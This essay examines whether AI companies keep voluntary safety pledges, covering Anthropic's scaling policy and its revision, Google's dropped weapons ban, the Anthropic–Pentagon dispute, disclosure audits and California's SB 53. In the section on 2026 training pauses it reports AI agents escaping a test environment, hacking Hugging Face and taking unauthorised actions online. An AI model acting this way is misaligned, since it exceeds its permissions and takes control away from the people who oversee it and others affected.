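Anthropic wrote the policy for dangers that its models did not yet pose. If a model passed a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards. If it could not put them in place in time, it was supposed to pause development and deployment. The company called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered its models at the time, and ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic described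 these two levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined.

In May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4, it had not established that the model was past the ASL-3 threshold for weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It activated the safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, which are separate AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also tightened its security to make the model harder to steal.

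In research that Anthropic published early in 2025, a version of the classifiers added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model, although the company was working on versions that needed less. Such safeguards also occasionally block harmless questions from biologists. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

Anthropic also claims that the policy worked as an "internal forcing function". It says that because staff had to treat certain safeguards as launch requirements for a model, a large and growing organisation understood their importance and worked on them faster. Anthropic says it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3.

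This is the best evidence so far that a voluntary pledge changed a safety decision at an AI lab. The policy was fairly specific, its condition was close enough to being met that Anthropic acted on it, and compliance cost money. Anthropic also cited the policy when it activated the safeguards, so it didn't invent the connection later.

It is less clear what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Anthropic says some other companies have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. They may have been copying the RSP, or any company with a model that might help terrorists would want a filter. The claim that the policy acted as a forcing function also comes from Anthropic, in a post that justified weakening the policy. A launch schedule from early 2025 would be stronger evidence, especially if it showed that product managers wanted to release Opus 4 before the classifiers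 were ready and were overruled.

Anthropic also narrowed its security requirements shortly before it had to meet them. It made the change in version 2.2 of its policy, issued on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle its models. The change is similar to the invented lab Larkfield raising its threshold after seeing early scores. Anthropic deserves credit for the safeguards it put in place against outsiders, but it did not meet the standard it had set before the trigger approached.

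### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced much of the policy. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | No such promise |
| ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological risks | In force since May 2025 | Kept, whatever rivals do |
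| Security against theft by hostile states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No longer a threshold |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

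Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that it could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most quick tests, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. The company had hoped its thresholds would help persuade governments and rivals that it was time to act, but it could not make a strong case while it was unsure whether its models had crossed them.

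The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might not be able to meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that reaching the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

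The RAND finding supports less of the change than it seems to, because it concerns level 5, and the requirement that Anthropic turned into a recommendation for the industry was level 4. Level 4 may be extremely expensive and may slow down research, but neither objection means that it is impossible.

Anthropic's more general argument is that if it stops while competitors continue, less careful companies will take the lead and it will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could lead to very expensive measures or even a pause. A strict rule can therefore make a company less honest about risk if the company itself decides when the rule applies.

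The promise to pause had also been weaker than many people thought. In a footnote to the original policy, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover a rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, but they say the company gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct it.

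They were rather negative about version 3.0 at first, then became more positive. They thought Anthropic's best option was to drop the promise openly, rather than keep it and fall behind or keep it and use the exception. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use and explain why the company decided to continue.

Their main worry was that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have caused a scandal, but few people will react as strongly if Anthropic admits in a report that the risk is too high and then defends the release. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review of its reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

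### Cheap to keep, then rewritten

The changes in version 3.0 fit the suspicion that Anthropic kept the policy while it was easy to follow and rewrote it before it became difficult. The company preserved the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had already put in place, and removed or softened requirements it had yet to meet.

The timing fits too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in February 2026 and acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work. To rule this out, it relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher. Less than three weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with Anthropic's duty to show it had reduced the risks. Under the rule for Larkfield, an outsider should still judge Anthropic by the old text.

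The theory of costly signals predicts that even a sincere company will drop or rewrite a demanding promise once competition means it would lose too much by keeping it. Anthropic's own explanation is hard to distinguish from this, because the company also says it would now lose too much by pausing alone, though it counts losses to safety research as well as to its business.

But a company that never meant to keep its promise could more easily have left it on its website, found every threshold too ambiguous to apply, and avoided a public argument. Anthropic instead announced the change and lost some people's trust. Companies rarely go to this trouble over a rule they can ignore, which suggests that staff expected the old policy to constrain them. The rewriting is evidence that the RSP was not purely ceremonial, though it also shows how easily the company could escape it.

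The part of Anthropic's pledge that promised a pause was never tested, because the company did not declare that a model had passed a threshold without the right safeguards.

### Pausing without a promise

Version 3.0 did not forbid pauses. Anthropic made clear in version 3.1, a minor revision in April 2026, that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and events that summer gave it a reason to do so.

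In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that this came after one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment, as part of the Hugging Face incident in July. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also acted because it got strong results on 7 August from tests of another unreleased model, Astra, and could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety framework. At that level, a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems by itself.

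Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safety measures held. By 1 September it too had paused some training, after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Nolan reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that AI agents in test environments had acted on the internet without permission.

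Anthropic paused about six months after it had stopped promising to. An incident had shown that its safeguards were not working as intended, and its main rival had already slowed down, so Anthropic had less to lose by waiting. This supports Anthropic's claim that labs find it easier to be careful together. It also suggests that a written promise to pause is neither necessary for a short pause nor the main cause of one.

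It doesn't show that the old promise was useless, though. Both companies paused only part of their work, while the old RSP implied that Anthropic would stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate, which could have lasted months or years and cost it much more. And Anthropic first used its risk report, one of the measures meant to make up for losing the promise, to argue against a pause.

A pledge may have had more influence at OpenAI, because the company cited a level it had defined in advance. But the breach at Hugging Face would have given OpenAI a strong reason to act anyway. The company is now rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

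### Google's ban on weapons work

Google made its best-known pledge to settle a dispute with its staff. On 7 June 2018, a few days after managers told employees that the company would not renew Project Maven, chief executive Sundar Pichai published a list of AI principles. Seven were general aims, such as being socially beneficial. Google also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

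The principles cannot have caused the decision on Maven, because Google published them afterwards. The protest is a better explanation. About 4,000 employees had signed the letter, roughly a dozen had resigned, and Google was competing hard for AI researchers, who could easily find work elsewhere. The contract was initially worth only about $9 million to Google, although leaked internal emails mentioned hopes of $250 million a year.

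The first real test came in October 2018, when Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, but it also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. Most observers expected Amazon to win. If Google had little chance, it gave up little by withdrawing, and its principles were a more flattering reason to cite than being unprepared.

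Google's later decisions support that reading. In December 2022, with the same principles still in force, it accepted a share of JEDI's successor, a contract worth up to $9 billion across four companies. This did not break the principles, because their weapons ban applied only to technologies whose main purpose was to cause injury, and a general cloud service does not have that purpose even if soldiers use it. The pledge clearly covered an AI-guided missile but not most of what the Pentagon wanted to buy.

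Protest had also become riskier for employees. In April 2024, some of them occupied Google offices to protest Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and the company fired about 50 people. The following month, around 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but it did not.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. The new principles still include commitments to human oversight and respect for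 international law and human rights.

Those are real constraints if Google applies them strictly, and there are serious arguments that democracies need AI for defence. But critics such as Human Rights Watch objected that Google had abandoned clear limits. It is easier to check whether a company has built a weapon than to settle whether it exercised appropriate oversight.

Google changed the text openly, as Anthropic did with the RSP, and apparently before it had to choose between its pledge and a weapons contract. It could then compete for military work without arguing over whether each project broke the rule. In July 2025 Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for advanced AI. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for any lawful purpose, although more than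 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse. Under the reported terms, the AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Google could not veto what the military did.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted firmer limits on the same two uses. American intelligence and defence agencies already used its models for tasks such as analysing documents, but its usage policy, the public rules for its customers, restricted surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic had enforced this policy before the dispute became famous. Semafor reported in September 2025 that the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it did not allow domestic surveillance. The refusals had irritated the White House.

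The Pentagon wanted access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree and threatened otherwise to end its contract and declare it a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might use for spying or sabotage.

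On 26 February Amodei refused, writing that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about present technology, since he accepted that countries might eventually need them and offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in illegal surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding how the military operates within the law. This objection has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's chief executive. But surveillance law was written before AI could combine scattered commercial data into a detailed picture of someone's life, so "lawful" uses may include much of what Anthropic feared.

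The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said it reflected the same two limits, but OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards. After criticism, OpenAI amended the agreement to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans more explicitly. The Pentagon was evidently willing to accept some written limits, so part of the dispute must have been about who would interpret them.

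Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. The company argued, among other things, that the government was retaliating against it for its speech. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had enough reason to see continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the court's phrase "ample support". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Press Rundown, the ruling left in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on defence contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

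Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also argued that he had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

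The refusal does well on the first four parts of the five-part test. Anthropic had named two uses, although people could disagree about what counts as "fully" autonomous or "mass" surveillance. The Pentagon asked it to give up the limits, and Amodei cited them when he refused. He already knew about the threatened designation, so he accepted the risk of a large loss.

### The written limit or the leaders

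Google and Anthropic faced similar temptations, but Anthropic risked far more money by keeping its limits than Google would have by keeping its ban. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and Google could have kept the ban without much financial damage or dropped it without losing many customers. Anthropic's $200 million contract was also small compared with its annualised revenue of about $14 billion in February 2026. But the designation could affect sales to every company that works for the Pentagon, and Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars that year.

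Giving in would have hurt Anthropic too. Hegseth's deadline turned a contract negotiation into a public test of the company's character, two days after critics had accused it of abandoning its main safety promise. Many of its employees had joined because they thought it was more careful than its rivals, and workers at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting its position. Refusing also won it customers, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days.

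By contrast, Google faced no deadline or ultimatum when it published the new principles in February 2025, and the staff who had forced it to act in 2018 had less power. Christensen and colleagues argue that commitments bind companies mainly through the people who hold them to their word. If they are right, Google's commitment had lost most of its force before the company deleted it.

It is harder to say how much the written limits themselves mattered. Anthropic's leaders weakened one written commitment when they published version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026, and two days later they risked billions of dollars to keep another by refusing the Pentagon's demand. Both commitments were equally easy to edit, so the fact that they were written down can't explain why the leaders treated them differently. A better explanation is that Amodei thought a unilateral pause would do no good, but that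 helping with mass surveillance would do direct harm. He had already warned against AI-powered surveillance and autonomous weapons in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Google's ban also lasted only as long as its leaders supported it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders reportedly obtained a promise that the military would not use their technology. In 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new principles, which dropped the ban. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, since wars and competition with China had changed the debate about defence.

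The text probably helped Anthropic in a smaller way. Its limits were narrow, and Amodei said Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included the two uses. He could present the refusal as keeping to existing terms, which was easier to defend than a new objection during a negotiation. The earlier refusals to law enforcement contractors also suggest that staff applied the usage policy to ordinary sales, without a public crisis or a statement from the chief executive. But nobody outside the company knows whether Amodei or another senior leader made the decision in those cases.

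## Audits of what AI companies promised and what they disclosed

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and OpenAI's computing pledge became famous partly because they were dramatic, so they may not be typical. Several groups of researchers have compared many companies, mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had made eight voluntary commitments. These covered subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The administration attached no penalties and set up no way to check what the companies did.

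Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with wording taken from the original commitments. They counted only evidence the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest.

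One indicator concerned access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, so the companies had promised to limit access to employees whose jobs required it. The researchers gave Anthropic 0 because its Responsible Scaling Policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that Anthropic restricted access to the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft each got 1 because they described a system for controlling access.

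The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13 per cent). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, because one of its tables gives Palantir full marks while the text lists it among the zeros. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models.

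These scores measure disclosure, not conduct. Let $c$ be the share of indicators that a company really satisfies, and $d$ the share of those for which it has published good enough evidence. If the company makes no false claims, its score is

$s = c \times d$

A company that scored 53 per cent could have kept every promise but documented only about half of them, or it could have kept about half and documented all of those. A company that kept every promise but published nothing would score zero. A company could also raise its score by making false claims, since the researchers could not inspect its offices or computers.

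Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and that too much detail about security could help thieves. But each of the three indicators on model weights was met by at least one company, so companies can evidently disclose something useful on the subject.

Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because the researchers gave full marks to companies whose models didn't produce any. Anthropic got four points this way. OpenAI came first because of a commitment on education and on research into problems such as climate change and cancer, which has little to do with dangerous AI. OpenAI satisfied two of the three indicators for that commitment and Anthropic satisfied none. Without it, Anthropic would lead OpenAI by 24 points to 23, out of a possible 27.

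### Did signing early make a difference?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect, so the gap does not show that signing early improved the companies' behaviour.

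Six of the seven early signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that published guidance on meeting voluntary commitments. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the average of the later group. This is some reason to think that company size or forum membership mattered more than the date of signing, though Inflection is only one company and Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

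A better study would compare changes over time. It would score companies that signed and similar companies that didn't, using documents from before and after July 2023, and calculate

$\text{effect} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$

where $S$ is the signatories' average score and $N$ the non-signatories'. If signatories rose from 40 to 60 per cent while non-signatories rose from 30 to 45, the estimated effect would be 5 points, although signatories ended up 15 points ahead. The method assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the commitments, so researchers would also want to see that they had been improving at similar rates beforehand.

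Suitable non-signatories are hard to find. Most leading American developers signed. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not, but all three were founded in 2023 and have almost no earlier record. The September signatories could serve as a comparison group, but only for two months. Even a perfect comparison of published documents might show only that signing led companies to write more down. Researchers would need inspections or internal records to find out whether the companies also protected their models better.

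### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks, policies similar to Anthropic's RSP. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that posed extreme risks but said regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

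The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the companies had not fully kept their promises, and named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is more favourable. It reports that by December 2025 four more companies had made the commitments, and 12 companies had published frameworks, including Meta and xAI.

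METR, a research organisation, and the Midas Project disagree over Meta and xAI mainly because METR counted published frameworks, while the Midas Project checked whether companies had met every part of the promise. METR also did its count ten months later. At the deadline, xAI had only a draft.

xAI's draft had specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe this sequence. They add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

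On the five-part test, the thresholds were specific and Grok 4 crossed one, but they were in a draft, which is a weaker promise than a final policy. There is no public record of whether anyone at xAI mentioned the thresholds before the release. The missing model card is the clearer failure, since publishing one would have taken xAI very little effort.

### Why scorecards disagree

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best provisions from all 12 would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. They scored only the frameworks' text, and gave less credit for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm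 promises.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including published policies, safety research, past incidents and military work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, gathered evidence up to June 2026, and a panel of seven experts assigned the grades. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

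| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Text of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The percentages in different columns are not comparable, because Stelling and colleagues used a much more demanding standard. But the order of the companies also changes. Meta comes slightly ahead of Google DeepMind for the text of its framework, which has more explicit plans for working out how a disaster might happen and monitoring models after release. DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases that leave the decision to the company. The institute's panel graded the two frameworks similarly, giving DeepMind a C and Meta a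 C−. DeepMind's overall lead comes from other subjects, such as information sharing, where it got a B− and Meta got a D+.

Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 21 per cent for how it defines and measures risk, the same as Anthropic. The institute's reviewers, however, saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and found nothing in its procedures that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release. A well-written threshold can therefore earn a company credit in one assessment and almost none in another.

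The panel's broader approach has its own problems. Experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell exactly what lowered a company's grade. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A careful company could reasonably refuse either. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

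One of its findings, which depends less on the panel's grading, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. If this is right, Anthropic's change to its RSP was part of a wider retreat, as the theory of costly signals would predict.

### Changes that companies did not announce

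A framework's score becomes out of date when the company revises the framework. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of the 12 companies' frameworks and compared the actual changes with those the companies reported. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and counted a change as material if it affected, for example, a threshold, the strength of an obligation or what the company had to disclose.

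For eight of the revisions, the company had published some account of what it changed. These revisions contained 392 material changes. The companies did not mention 118 of them, and mentioned another 134 only vaguely, without making clear what had changed or in which direction. The share of changes that a reader could not properly identify was therefore

$\frac{118 + 134}{392} \approx 64\%$

or 30 per cent if vague mentions count as disclosure. Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for AI that accelerated research to, say, twice its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the figure and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

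Zhu also found that 75 per cent of changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. When 173 new commitments are included, just under half of all material changes weakened or removed a commitment. Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened, and added 57 new ones.

The evidence of decoupling is that the companies failed to properly identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened their commitments, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened them. Zhu points out that staff who were simply missing details in a complicated document would have no reason to miss bad news more often. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this pattern, because organisations want outsiders to see the structures they add. The pattern does not require deliberate concealment, since employees who write announcements may just be more enthusiastic about new safeguards.

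The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. The others were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only vaguely. They agreed much more often about whether the company had mentioned it at all.

### When a framework becomes law

Some safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies most strictly to companies that have used at least $10^{26}$ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework and follow it. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for not complying with its own framework. The law also protects employees who report violations.

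New York's RAISE Act is similar. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

| Rules | Start | Safety framework | Time limit for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish it and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
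| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, but with more detail | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | Meet listed criteria and send it to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Once one of these laws applies, a framework has legal force. But California lets companies decide most of what their frameworks say. A company can be fined for continuing past a threshold where it promised to pause, but it runs little risk if it promised only to consider its options. The law may therefore make companies keep their promises but also encourage them to promise less. For the smallest company covered by the strictest rules, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

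The EU code leaves companies less freedom. They must plan for theft by insiders as well as outsiders, and normally have to let qualified independent evaluators test a new model. Such outside testing is closer to the certification that Responsible Care eventually adopted than to its original self-assessment.

There is still little evidence on compliance. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than the RSP. If California can enforce only the compliance framework, Anthropic's more ambitious promises will remain voluntary. Anthropic revised the framework three times by July 2026 and listed the changes, but Zhu found that it had withdrawn the earlier versions, so readers could not check the list against them.

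SB 53 also requires companies to justify any material change to a framework within 30 days. This requirement does not seem to have made revisions more transparent. By the stricter measure, companies failed to identify 60 per cent of material changes in the three pre-2026 revisions Zhu examined and 67 per cent in the five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law had any effect. A company can also justify a revision in general terms without listing each promise it weakened. Zhu recommends requiring a complete list.

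The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

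OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with the model. That clarification came late, because a company shouldn't be able to decide what its promise means on the day it has to keep it. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-term independence and relied on indirect ones. On the five-part test, the model had reached a defined level and OpenAI could have lost customers by waiting, but the two sides disagreed about whether that level triggered the safeguards. The law did not visibly delay the release, but it gave critics a legal argument, and OpenAI had to defend its interpretation in public. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

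*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The law defines the catastrophes companies must plan for as those causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California for stricter rules. An expert told Fortune (2026) that such rules might help prevent a disaster but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

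## What missions do for hiring, retention and legitimacy

A lab can benefit from a safety commitment that never changes its decisions. If the commitment persuades talented people to work for less, or customers and politicians to trust the lab, its leaders have enough reason to publish it. The effect on hiring is easy to test, because experimenters can randomly choose which applicants hear about an employer's good works.

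### Working for less

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited people for short jobs on two online marketplaces and told only some of them about the employer's social responsibility. All of them could state the lowest pay they would accept. According to Columbia Business School, the marketplaces were Elance, where programmers and graphic designers found work, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pennies.

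In the first experiment, the message lowered the average pay demand only slightly, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have asked for. In the second, people who got the message asked for 44 per cent less.

Burbano told Columbia Business School that even purely self-interested people prefer socially responsible employers, because a company that treats the community well seems more likely to treat its staff well. If this is also true of AI labs, a mission will attract both people who believe in it and people who expect to be treated well, and only the believers are likely to defend the mission when that requires sacrifice.

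An employer's message about its good works can also affect how much people do after they're hired. Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that online workers were more willing to take on extra work after reading about the employer's charitable giving, especially if they were already inclined to help others. At a lab, that extra effort could go into testing a model or launching it sooner.

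This generosity has limits. When other experimenters made workers donate part of their wages to a social cause, small and moderate donations raised productivity, but large ones lowered it and made people less willing to take the job.

These were brief jobs for strangers, so the 44 per cent figure doesn't measure what a mission is worth to an AI lab. A researcher choosing between labs can spend weeks asking about them and may be comparing offers worth millions. But the experiments show that a few sentences about good intentions can save an employer money.

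### OpenAI's first recruits

OpenAI's founders discussed recruitment openly in their emails, many of which Musk's lawsuit made public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In November 2015, Brockman wrote that the launch announcement should above all appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk told Altman in December that its whole point was to attract top talent. In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped that the best people would care more about OpenAI's goal and structure.

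In January 2016, an acquaintance warned Musk that publishing everything about AI might be dangerous. Sutskever replied to Musk and the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

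OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in a post about its dispute with Musk, but the quotation in the main text stops just before the part about recruitment. The company published the full email with the post, and VentureBeat quoted the missing words.

The email is strong evidence because Sutskever wrote it privately, at the time, to people he had no need to impress. While OpenAI was promising in its tax returns to share its plans openly, its leaders already expected to share less later and valued openness partly because it helped them hire. But the email is about openness, not safety, and Sutskever's reason for sharing less was a safety concern that somebody unscrupulous might use published research to build a dangerous AI.

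The founders also planned to use a safety commitment in hiring. In November 2015, Altman proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before the company released any technology that might endanger humanity. He wanted to mention this rule in researchers' employment contracts. Such a rule could reassure recruits and constrain the company.

OpenAI used pay as well as its mission to keep its founding team. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers. He thought the staff were motivated by the mission but wanted to raise their pay anyway, to show that OpenAI would take care of them. The next day the company added $100,000 to each founding team member's salary of $175,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers.

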